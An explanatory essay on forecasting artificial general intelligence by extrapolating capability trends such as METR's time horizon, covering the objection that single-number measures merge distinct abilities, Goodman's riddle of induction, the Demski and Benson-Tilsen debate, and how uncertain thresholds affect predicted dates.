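# Extrapolating AI Capability Trends to General Intelligence: The Objection to a Single Scale, and the Replies

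## Trend forecasts, single-number measures and the objection to them

Trend extrapolation is a way to forecast a quantity by assuming that its regular pattern of change will continue. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, a machine that can learn and perform well across nearly all the kinds of thinking that humans do. Forecasters plot the performance of successive AI systems on some measure, extend the line, and look for the point where it reaches a level they regard as general intelligence. Critics object that the measure merges distinct abilities into one number, which can keep rising even if some of those abilities don't improve.

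### Language models and their scores

Most of these forecasts concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds it text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions closer. Later stages reward the model for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check. Developers also give models a memory and software tools, which let them work through a long series of steps towards a goal. Such systems are usually called agents.

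A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and that others cannot, even after searching the web for half an hour. Random guessing scores 25%, and in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better. A year later OpenAI's o1 reached 70%, about level with the PhDs, and by the end of 2024 the best score was near 90%. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that the best models all scored near the maximum and it no longer separated them.

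Saturation makes forecasting harder because a percentage score cannot rise past 100. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that the tests that would challenge the models of 2035 do not exist yet, so nobody can forecast scores on them. One way around this is to use a scale that covers many tests of different difficulty. Any scale that places each AI system at one point is a single-number measure.

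Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), working with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is now the single-number measure that appears most often in forecasts. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Another single-number measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks.

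### What people mean by AGI, and why the date matters to them

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observed in *From AGI to ASI* that human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a serious aim over the last decade. Researchers and commentators still disagree about what the term means. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines AGI in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, instead describes it as something that changes the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out and then doing a great deal of it.

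A machine might come close to meeting Todd's definition by accumulating enough skills, while Benson-Tilsen's definition depends on how a machine acquires new ones. Even a single author can get different dates from different definitions. In the first version of the article, from March 2025, Todd thought AGI was more or less here already if it meant reasoning better than almost anyone given an hour, but might take a good deal longer if it meant doing almost all remote work more cheaply than a person.

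The date matters because people plan around it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a period of very rapid progress in which people would face consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. Anyone who expects that period within three years will favour measures that work within three years. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people trying to reduce the risk of extinction already lean too far towards plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) said that starting a European alternative to the American systems is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

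### A worked example: the 2025 case for AGI by 2030

Todd's article of March 2025 is a clear example of a trend forecast. It used several benchmarks but relied heavily on the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do by how long they take a human expert. On METR's software and computer-use tasks, AI could do only tasks of a couple of seconds in 2020, but tasks of almost an hour by 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Todd extended the line to forecast that AI would be able to do tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028.

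If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A horizon of one hour at the start of 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach about 116 hours after 48 months, or about three working weeks. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would reach 4,096 hours over the same period, or about two working years.

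Todd also based the forecast on what was driving the trend. Developers were using over four times as much computing power each year to train leading models, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective. Together these produced a twelvefold yearly rise in what Todd called "effective compute". Developers were also improving models by training them to reason, letting them think for longer and building better agents. Todd expected all of this to continue until at least 2028 and then to run into shortages of money, electricity and chips around 2030. Either AI would by then be good enough to speed up its own development, or progress would slow. Todd considered the two outcomes about equally likely, but admitted that the estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

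In the 2025 version, Todd forecast a horizon of six hours by the end of 2026. The horizon had passed 16 hours by September 2026 because the doubling time had shortened to about four months. In his October 2026 revision, Todd extrapolated from a stricter measure, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time, which was then three hours. He projected that this would reach a month in 2028 and multiple years a year or two later.

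### Three inferences from one line

A forecast of this kind can involve three separate inferences, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest kind of forecast extends a single trend. A forecaster might reason that because the time horizon has doubled every few months, it will double again. The forecaster needs no view about what intelligence is, but must assume that whatever drove the past increase will continue at a similar rate, which is far from guaranteed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. A forecast based only on the earlier points would have been too low, while using only the later points requires assuming that the faster pace will last.

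Using a trend line to predict other measured abilities is a larger step. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to do this. Some predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a general score, then use that to predict the benchmark score. Apollo Research's version for general readers, which has the same title, uses the release date to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It then uses the rating to predict how well agents will do on benchmarks of software repair, cybersecurity and AI research engineering.

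The second link in that chain depends on different abilities continuing to correlate as they have so far. A major strength of the approach is that anyone can check its forecasts. The researchers backtested their methods by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results, and their forecasts for future models can be compared with those models' actual scores once they are available.

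Forecasters can't check the inference from a trend line to general intelligence in this way, because no benchmark measures general intelligence as such. They have to decide which point on the line corresponds to it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, treats a tenfold yearly rise in the horizon as suggesting AGI in about three years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's graph and suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the doubling of task length as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months or so, which is a different claim. A model that can finish a two-hour programming job when its predecessor could manage only a one-hour job is not necessarily twice as good at programming, let alone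 at everything else.

Ord pointed out that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. Todd argues in a revised article that an AI that can do year-long coding tasks can likely do days or weeks of messier knowledge work, and that this would be close to AGI. That may be right, but the measured trend covers only coding, AI engineering and cybersecurity. The rest of the forecast depends on a belief about how far skill at well-defined tasks carries over to ill-defined ones. Todd says the best case against the forecast is that this skill may not carry over, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

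### The objection and the reply

The compression objection is that a single-number measure merges distinct abilities, so its trend does not support conclusions about each of them. It is aimed mainly at the inference from the trend to general intelligence. It has some force against using the trend to predict other measured abilities when they have little in common with the tasks behind the number, and hardly any against forecasting the measure's own next values.

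The objection relies on the idea of a faculty, an ability that can be present or absent, or improve, independently of others. Suppose that an index averages ten faculties, that nine of them rise from 40 points to 90, and that the tenth stays at 5. The index rises from 36.5 to 81.5, and no one could tell from the index alone that one faculty has not improved. The problem is worse if the index omits the tenth faculty. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen made this complaint about a well-known graph that ranks language models on a ladder from preschooler to smart high-schooler and upwards, replying that the graph holds on some dimensions but fails on others that are important. This raises the question of what justifies the induction from tasks already mastered to truly novel ones.

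Benson-Tilsen compared the forecast to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to eight and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had invented several other technologies. METR's time horizon may also measure more than task length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, while the long ones also demand specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving.

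Defenders reply that abilities have tended to rise together, that people who bet against the trend have a poor record, and that nobody needs a full theory of intelligence to see where AI is heading. Todd's favourite example is a 2022 claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that no text could teach a language model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-4 easily answered a question about this. Demski argued more generally that researchers who find a weakness can try one remedy after another until something works, and that they need not repair every weakness if AI becomes good enough at AI research. Demski compared the situation to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The level was once under an inch and is now several feet, and it seemed odd to Demski to insist on a special reason before worrying about a flood. Demski granted that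 the two of them also disagreed about what counts as the water level, which restates the compression objection.

In the end, Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, and Benson-Tilsen gave the work under way at the leading companies less than a 4% chance.

### Where evidence could help

Some of this disagreement is philosophical. Before any data come in, one can ask whether "capability" is a projectible category, meaning one whose observed members are good evidence about its unobserved members. In a later comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen doubted that it is, arguing that search engines were also a huge jump in what computers could do. One can also ask whether anyone could use a trend to predict when AI will cross a threshold that nobody knows how to describe.

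Other parts of the objection can be tested. In humans, scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and a century of research on that finding shows what a single score can validly summarise, at least in people. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the few dimensions that best account for many scores, can test whether AI models show the same pattern. Measurement theory can help determine whether equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

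Past extrapolations show how often extending a trend line gave a correct forecast, and for which kinds of quantity. Comparing AI progress on programming with progress on messier work, including paid work, tests whether the first brings the second. The most direct test is to pick an ability that critics say AI lacks, such as forming new concepts or learning from little data, and measure it separately as general scores rise.

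## Whether "capability" is a category that supports induction

Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Forecasting AGI from a capability trend is an induction, because the forecaster infers from AI systems having learned one kind of task after another that they will learn the remaining kinds. This inference works only if "capability" is a projectible category, meaning one whose observed cases are evidence about its unobserved cases.

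Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that it is. He developed the argument in the 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, in later comments under it, and in the 2025 debate with Abram Demski. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do many more tasks than they could a few years ago. Forecasters infer that AI will soon do the rest, including tasks that need truly new ideas.
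2. The inference is sound only if the tasks AI has mastered are good evidence about the tasks it has not.
3. "Capability" is too loose a category to guarantee this, because it covers abilities that arise in different ways.
4. Success at a task is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it used to seem. Language models do many things that people thought required general intelligence, yet fail at others that should then be easy.
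5. Much of the past improvement came from training on human writing, which cannot supply the same boost again.
6. The trend therefore leaves the date of AGI very uncertain, and anyone who expects it within a few years needs some other reason.

In the debate, Benson-Tilsen complained that forecasters leave out a premise. They might believe that the tasks AI can do will keep getting steadily more novel, as they have so far, that uncreative AI can help human researchers build creative AI, or that today's AI is already fully creative. Each belief needs different evidence, so he asked Demski to choose. Demski relied on the growing novelty of the tasks AI can do and on AI's help with research.

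### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Earlier philosophers had asked why the past should be a guide to the future. Goodman pointed out that even if it is, people still have to choose which past regularities to extend. Learning that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a good reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but learning that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the other men are too.

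Goodman's best-known example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so we cannot use past fit to choose between them. But the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be blue.

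Similarly, AI progress fits more than one description. One is that AI keeps improving at tasks. Another is that it keeps improving at tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the training data. The 2023 essay says developers have optimised language models for tasks of this kind. Benchmarks usually consist of short tasks with clear scores, so most benchmark results fit both descriptions. But the two lead to different predictions about long, ill-defined work, which few benchmarks cover.

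The riddle alone does not favour the critics, because anyone can invent a word like "grue" to cast doubt on any prediction, even that the sun will rise tomorrow. Critics also need a specific reason to suspect the broader description. Nobody has such a reason to expect emeralds to change colour, but the critics do have one for AI. Training uses examples and feedback, so progress may well depend on having plenty of both.

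Philosophers have proposed several ways to recognise a projectible category. Goodman thought people rightly prefer terms they have already used in many predictions. "Capability" does fairly well by that standard, although forecasters have mostly used it to predict other benchmark scores. W. V. Quine connected projectibility with natural kinds, such as copper, and Richard Boyd later explained natural kinds by the mechanisms that make their properties occur together. Boyd's account is the most useful here because it suggests investigating whether the things that make AI better at familiar tasks also make it better at unfamiliar ones.

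### Search engines and school grades

Benson-Tilsen's search-engine example, from a later comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, shows how a loose category can mislead. A search engine finds poems that people have written, which is a different activity from writing them. Someone who ignored this difference might say that computers used to be unable to write poems and can now produce one as good as the American poet Billy Collins's from a few keystrokes, and might mistake this for a step towards a machine that composes poetry.

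He calls this kind of reasoning "mushing", roughly meaning drawing many conclusions from a category without trying hard enough to divide it into smaller ones. He admitted that he had not yet worked out how mushing differs from ordinary categorisation. This is a weakness in the argument, since all induction ignores some differences. For example, a doctor who expects a drug to work on the next patient ignores thousands of differences between that patient and earlier ones.

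The essay also warns that most members of a category are much weaker than the strongest. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Some people argue that evolution also produced human intelligence through a kind of self-play, and conclude that AI researchers already have most of what they need. Benson-Tilsen replied that the self-play in evolution, and in children's games, involves many more ideas than making a program play a copy of itself.

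Demski thought that language models had moved well beyond systems built for one purpose. He said that if every AI system ever made were arranged from narrow to general, there would be an extremely large gap between language models and everything else. He also asked why Benson-Tilsen was so sure that past AI progress was the wrong guide to future progress. The comparison with search engines fails in one important respect, because a search engine can only return existing poems, while a language model can write one on a subject no poet has covered and then revise it on request. The model's ability clearly extends beyond the stored examples, but this does not show how far.

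The school-grade chart that the two argued about comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chart shows the effective computing power behind successive GPT models and likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner extended the line to reach an automated AI researcher by about 2027. The line measures an input to AI development, so its straightness cannot confirm that the comparisons with people are right.

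Demski had drawn up a similar ladder earlier in the debate, starting from how well the models wrote. He placed GPT-2 at middle-school level, GPT-3 at high-school level and GPT-4 at undergraduate level in every subject at once. The two ladders differ by at least one stage on all three models, which suggests that the labels are loose impressions. Demski mentioned exceptions himself. GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. Models also did poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. (ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since reported a score of 95.8% on a harder version.)

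Even so, Demski found the chart roughly right. He expected the AI of 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as much as GPT-4 had resembled a smart high-schooler. Benson-Tilsen called this "utterly wrong" because of the dimensions on which the chart fails. Demski replied that his view was not far from Benson-Tilsen's and agreed that the failures were important. By the end they disagreed mainly about how important the failures were, and neither had a way to measure that.

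### Two abilities and one index

A small example shows what a forecaster can and cannot learn from an index. Suppose that ability A is solving well-defined programming problems and ability B is forming new concepts. Over four years, A scores 20, 40, 60 and 80, while B stays at 5. An index gives A 90% of the weight:

index = 0.9A + 0.1B

The index rises by 18 points a year, from 18.5 to 36.5, 54.5 and 72.5, so a forecaster predicts 90.5 for the fifth year. If A reaches 100, the forecast is exactly right even though B has not changed.

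The table compares this with a second case, in which B rises with A.

| Year | A | B (no change) | Index | B (rises with A) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 18.5 | 5 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 36.5 | 10 | 37 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 54.5 | 15 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 72.5 | 20 | 74 |
| 5 (forecast) | 100 | 5 | 90.5 | 25 | 92.5 |

The two indices never differ by more than two points, so with ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell from the index which case was real, although B ends up five times as high in one as in the other. A single reading is even less informative, since an index of 72.5 could come from scores of 80 on A and 5 on B, 75 and 50, or 70 and 95.

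Separate scores for A and B would solve the problem, because a researcher could then check whether B rises when the index does. Testing models trained in different ways would also help, since A and B might rise together under one kind of training but not under another. Both checks require a test for B.

The forecast for B succeeds if A and B have a common cause. For example, if a larger model or more training improves both, a forecaster can predict B even from an index that hardly measures it. In the second case B is always a quarter of A, so a forecaster who knew this could find B by dividing the index by 3.7.

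A common cause may also take effect late. Forming new concepts might require a certain level of skill at solving problems, so B could stay at 5 until A reached 80 and then climb quickly. Someone who had predicted this would be right, even though four years of data gave no sign of it. But a link that has held for years can break. If developers start training directly on the kind of problem that tests A, A may rise without B, and a formula that fitted earlier models will overestimate B in later ones.

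The index may never expose the problem, because people who maintain an index add harder tests when the old ones become saturated. If those are harder tests of A, the line can keep rising while B remains at 5. With a fixed set of tests, the line would have to bend once A reached 100, because the index could then rise only if B did.

### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen thinks that language models lack something like B because they can produce the right sentences without the understanding that those sentences would indicate in a person. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could adapt the ideas to fit it. In the 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference fails for language models because they learn from far more text than anyone could read,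 and developers train them on exactly the kinds of task that have many examples.

When language models began to do impressive things, people concluded that researchers had built something with surprisingly general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but he thinks people should also have concluded that those things require less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update.

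Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference it can make. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, and T the observation that it can do some impressive task. The odds on G after observing T equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(T given G) / P(T given not G)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of G starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that every generally intelligent system can do the task. Someone who thinks only 1% of other systems could do it multiplies the odds by 100 and becomes 92% sure of G. Someone who thinks half of the others could do it multiplies the odds by 2 and becomes 18% sure.

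Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* offers a parallel from computer graphics, recalling a yearly film show of the latest techniques. Each year's images looked real until the next year's films included something they had lacked, such as hair that flows naturally when a person moves. This helps the critics, since it shows how an impressive system can lack something its admirers do not notice, but it also helps the forecasters, since researchers kept supplying the missing parts.

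Demski accepted part of the missing update. He had expected a machine this fluent in conversation to understand much more than language models do. In his longer scenario, that expectation was mistaken. In his shorter one, it was right but premature, and today's models are like the first aeroplanes, with the remaining abilities still to come.

Nick Tarleton, commenting on the essay, thought the missing update weakens the induction without invalidating it. Tarleton suggested extending a different trend, how much capability AI has gained per new idea. So far the gains have been larger than people who expected AGI to need many ideas would have predicted. This is a better argument than extending a benchmark score because it addresses the claim that many ideas are still missing. But it still treats capability as a single quantity, and a few ideas might have produced large gains only in the abilities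 that were easiest to improve.

### How creative the models are

Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important ability is forming ideas for oneself, which he calls originariness. He says children largely work out what a chair is on their own and then learn the word for it, whereas a language model copies the concept from people's writing. An idea can be originary without being new to the world, as when someone independently reinvents a known theorem.

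Demski replied that current models are slightly creative. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which did not appear in the training data. Benson-Tilsen thought the model already had the concepts it needed to describe the function and had only learned to connect them to a name. The experiment shows that a model can infer an unstated rule, but not that it can form a concept absent from its training data.

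The distinction between a little ability and none matters because a weak ability might grow with larger models and better training, while an absent one would require an invention. Benson-Tilsen thought that a trained model had a tiny amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, as opposed to crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill. He wanted a reason to expect much more fluid intelligence within a couple of years, and in his closing remarks he said he was still waiting for one.

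In 2025, Demski could learn category theory from a language model as if from an interactive textbook, and he found no flaw in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes, and when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, it typically assumed what it was supposed to prove. He suspected this was mostly because training rewarded models for giving an answer and not for admitting that they were stuck. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which supports his expectation that the weakness would shrink. It is less clear that these proofs meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, since his predictions were about inventing mathematical concepts, doing insightful science and learning from far less data.

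Demski also worried that people would keep redefining "creativity" as whatever AI cannot yet do. He compared this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not, a role that shrinks with each discovery. The word "creativity" is loose enough to allow this. On a literal reading, a calculator is creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, while in hindsight almost any innovation can look like an obvious application of existing ideas. If critics choose the crucial ability from whatever AI currently fails to do, they will always find one, and its absence will be poor evidence that AI lacks anything fundamental.

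Benson-Tilsen finds requests for a precise test frustrating. He argues that tests favour short tasks with clear results and so tend to leave out what he has in mind. In a comment on the 2023 essay, he added that people often make sound judgements that they could not turn into a well-defined bet, such as whether a defendant intended to commit a crime. That is true, but courts have procedures for challenging such judgements. Without a similar procedure, forecasters cannot know what evidence would change a critic's mind.

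A critic can avoid the difficulty by saying in advance what result would change their mind. Cole Wyeth, commenting on the debate, thought creativity was the wrong weakness to stress and language models were much more obviously bad at agency (getting things done). A model that ran a vending-machine business had made worse decisions than a high-school student would. Wyeth promised to reconsider if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's measure has now passed that level, although its tasks are tidier than much professional software work.

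### Horses, dams and the causes of past progress

Even when abilities rise together, a forecast can fail because the cause of the rise runs out. Benson-Tilsen makes this point with a comparison to horse-drawn carriages. He thinks of each new idea as a new dimension of progress. Any one dimension has diminishing returns, but technology as a whole continues to improve because people find new ones. He therefore expects AI to keep improving but doubts that the current ideas will lead to AGI. If he is right, the date of AGI depends on when people have the next ideas, which the past trend does little to predict.

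Demski agreed with most of this, but thought that particular ideas matter less in AI. In his reading of the field's history, quite different methods have worked about equally well when researchers put similar amounts of ingenuity and computing power into them. If so, AI is better compared to vehicles in general, and the trend is safer to extend.

Benson-Tilsen also answered Demski's image of water rising behind a dam. He imagined another dam further upstream, which someone had opened a little, then a lot, and then completely. This had made the water below rise quickly, but with the upper dam already fully open, it made no sense to assume that the level would keep rising at the same rate. The upper dam stands for human data. Language models improved rapidly because developers distilled a huge store of human writing into them, and they can do that only once. Benson-Tilsen allowed that other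 streams might have their own dams, but nobody knew how many there were or when they would open.

Demski thought the water from the first dam was still arriving, or that it would burst a second one by helping people automate AI research. He also pointed out that developers had already found new sources of improvement twice. At first, language models learned only to imitate human text, so they could not go far beyond what people can write in large quantities. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raised the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. With o1 in September 2024, OpenAI began to reward answers that a computer could check, including some that no human could produce. Demski had conceded early in the debate that his school-grade ladder was not enough by itself, because models trained on human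 data might stop improving at human level. He expected progress to continue anyway because of the new methods.

Later evidence supports him on this point. If human writing had been the only important source of improvement, progress should have slowed after 2025. Instead, METR's time horizon began to double faster. But automatic checking works only where a computer can recognise a good answer. In the forum post *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted that training that relies on it would not generalise much to areas where checking is hard. Most of METR's tasks have checkable answers, so faster progress on them does not test that prediction.

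*A Bear Case* makes a related complaint about scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves as developers increase its size and training. Ruthenis accepts the formulas but notes that they predict perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. General intelligence and practical usefulness are different quantities and may not improve at the same rate.

The 2023 essay applies the same reasoning to computing power. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that AGI was unusually likely to arrive while developers were increasing computing power unusually fast, because each year they would try more of the amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen thought this argument held only if the other necessary inputs were growing too. He thought one of them was original thinking about the nature of intelligence, and that many of the new researchers were instead enlarging and applying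 existing ideas.

Demski did not rely on computing power alone either. He used an estimate that the largest training runs would grow 568-fold between mid-2025 and July 2030. He put the chance of superintelligence (AI that can do almost anything better than humans) by that date at no more than 10% if nothing else changed.

### How the debate ended

Benson-Tilsen concluded that people should spread their forecasts over a long period. In the 2023 essay he offered rough guesses of a 3–10% chance that AGI would arrive within 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance that it would arrive in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. His underlying reason was that building a mind, like building a bridge, requires knowing how to make the parts work together, and that the absence of obstacles is not enough.

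Demski replied that a pile of steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one. He added that the argument he was answering, if made before anyone had built a bridge, would have shown that bridges were a long way off. Benson-Tilsen agreed that builders make a difference, but said that to predict a bridge within a few years, one would also want to have seen the main elements of the design working. He thought Demski was unclear about whether existing language models counted as such a demonstration.

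Mateusz Bagiński questioned Demski's view that researchers could fix the models' weaknesses one at a time. If the weaknesses share a hidden source, each repair may leave that source in place, and new weaknesses will keep appearing. Demski replied that every repair also makes AI more useful for finding the next one, so researchers might succeed before they understood the source. While Demski's forecast depends on successes having a common cause, Bagiński's doubt reverses the two-ability problem by depending on a common cause of failures.

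Demski's final estimate was lower than the 60% chance of AGI by 2030 that Benson-Tilsen challenged for much of the debate. After reading the 2023 essay and *A Bear Case*, Demski considered what would have to happen for AI to begin improving itself explosively before 2030. Developers had been introducing a major new training method about once every two years, so they had time to find only one or two more before AI became a substantial help with research. Either those methods would have to produce AI assistants capable of major innovation, or larger training runs would have to do so without new methods before the money ran short in about 2028. He was not sure this was plausible, and lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%.

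They disagreed about what creativity is and how much of it AI research requires. Demski still thought that fast, uncreative help might be enough, with human researchers doing the rest. But he accepted that, on some definitions, his forecast depended on current models being at least a little creative, because AI with no creativity could hardly start a wave of innovation.

Demski said that much of the disagreement depends on whether the data that developers can realistically obtain contains enough of what makes people intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thought it does not. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and leave out almost all of the false starts, discarded combinations and small private rules of thumb that led to them, so a model trained on their papers gets very little data about the process of thinking. Demski agreed that the process is mostly hidden, but expected models to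 acquire much of it anyway. He argued that a model that reasons in writing would at some point have to invent new abstractions as it worked to keep getting better at proving theorems.

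## Whether a trend can forecast a threshold without a theory of intelligence

A forecaster can accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still expect AGI by a certain date. People often predict things they cannot define exactly. But the forecaster needs some reason to think that AGI lies at a particular point on the trend line, and such a reason is hard to find without knowing what intelligence consists of.

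### Reading an outcome off a line

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but they do not say when. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But they argue that people rarely care about the line's height for its own sake and want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches that height.

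Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers can project it into the future, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can tell in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess. Developers have to run the model to find out. In the same way, nobody knows where the trend line will be when AI becomes able to kill everyone.

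The chess example is a little too strong. Once several models have played chess, a researcher can plot their results against their perplexity and fit a curve, much as Pimpale and colleagues did with general scores and agent benchmarks. Nobody can fit a useful curve for an ability that no model has shown, because every observation is zero. Goodman's riddle applies here again, since a curve that stays at zero forever fits those observations as well as one that turns upwards next year.

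Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar point from the opposite side in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He was responding to alarm in May 2026 about METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete 16-hour software tasks half the time. Marcus pointed out that this did not mean the model could do most of what people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly.

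Marcus treats the gap between the trend line and general intelligence as a reason for calm. It gives no comfort to those who fear AGI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, because if developers can find the threshold only by building and testing systems, they might cross it without warning.

### How much an unknown threshold matters

If a measure grows exponentially, a forecaster can be very unsure of the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. Suppose that the time horizon is now *H*, that it doubles every *d* months, and that AGI corresponds to a horizon of *T*. The wait in months is

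*d* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and shows the wait for three possible thresholds.

| Horizon that corresponds to AGI | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 49 months | 86 months |

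The highest threshold is about 480 times the lowest, but a trend that doubles every four months goes from one to the other in only three years. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares on the question of dates, and it explains why forecasters who disagree about the threshold can still agree that AGI is close.

The calculation assumes that some time horizon corresponds to AGI. If AGI also needs an ability that METR's tasks do not involve, no time horizon is long enough, and the formula gives a date for something else. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of this should move 40% of the probability out of the few years the formula gives and spread it over a much longer period.

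### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments against superhuman AI that offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. According to this proof, there are infinitely many such metrics, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but say the predictions concern a more general largeness.

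Another of the proofs is that engineers will never build anything bigger than a person, because biologists do not fully understand how a fertilised egg grows into an adult. It parodies the demand for a theory of intelligence. Shipbuilders did not need to know how children grow, but they did need to know how to make a hull float, and Benson-Tilsen thinks AI developers lack that more practical kind of knowledge.

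Daniel Reeves draws on the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday. Reeves had argued that the whole range of human intelligence might be a narrow band, which AI could leap across before anyone noticed. Readers objected that nobody can place all minds on one line, since AI was far better than people at chess and arithmetic but far worse at being a useful employee. Reeves called this a quibble. He proposed defining AGI as the point at which people can no longer identify any way AI is less capable than humans. He argued that this point still comes even though it may be hard to locate, just as a child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee even though nobody can name the day it happens.

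This definition deals neatly with the problem of choosing an index, because a system that is at least as good as people at everything will match or beat them however anyone weights the abilities. But it makes the date depend on whichever ability develops last. If ability *i* reaches human level in year *T*ᵢ, then AGI arrives in year

max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

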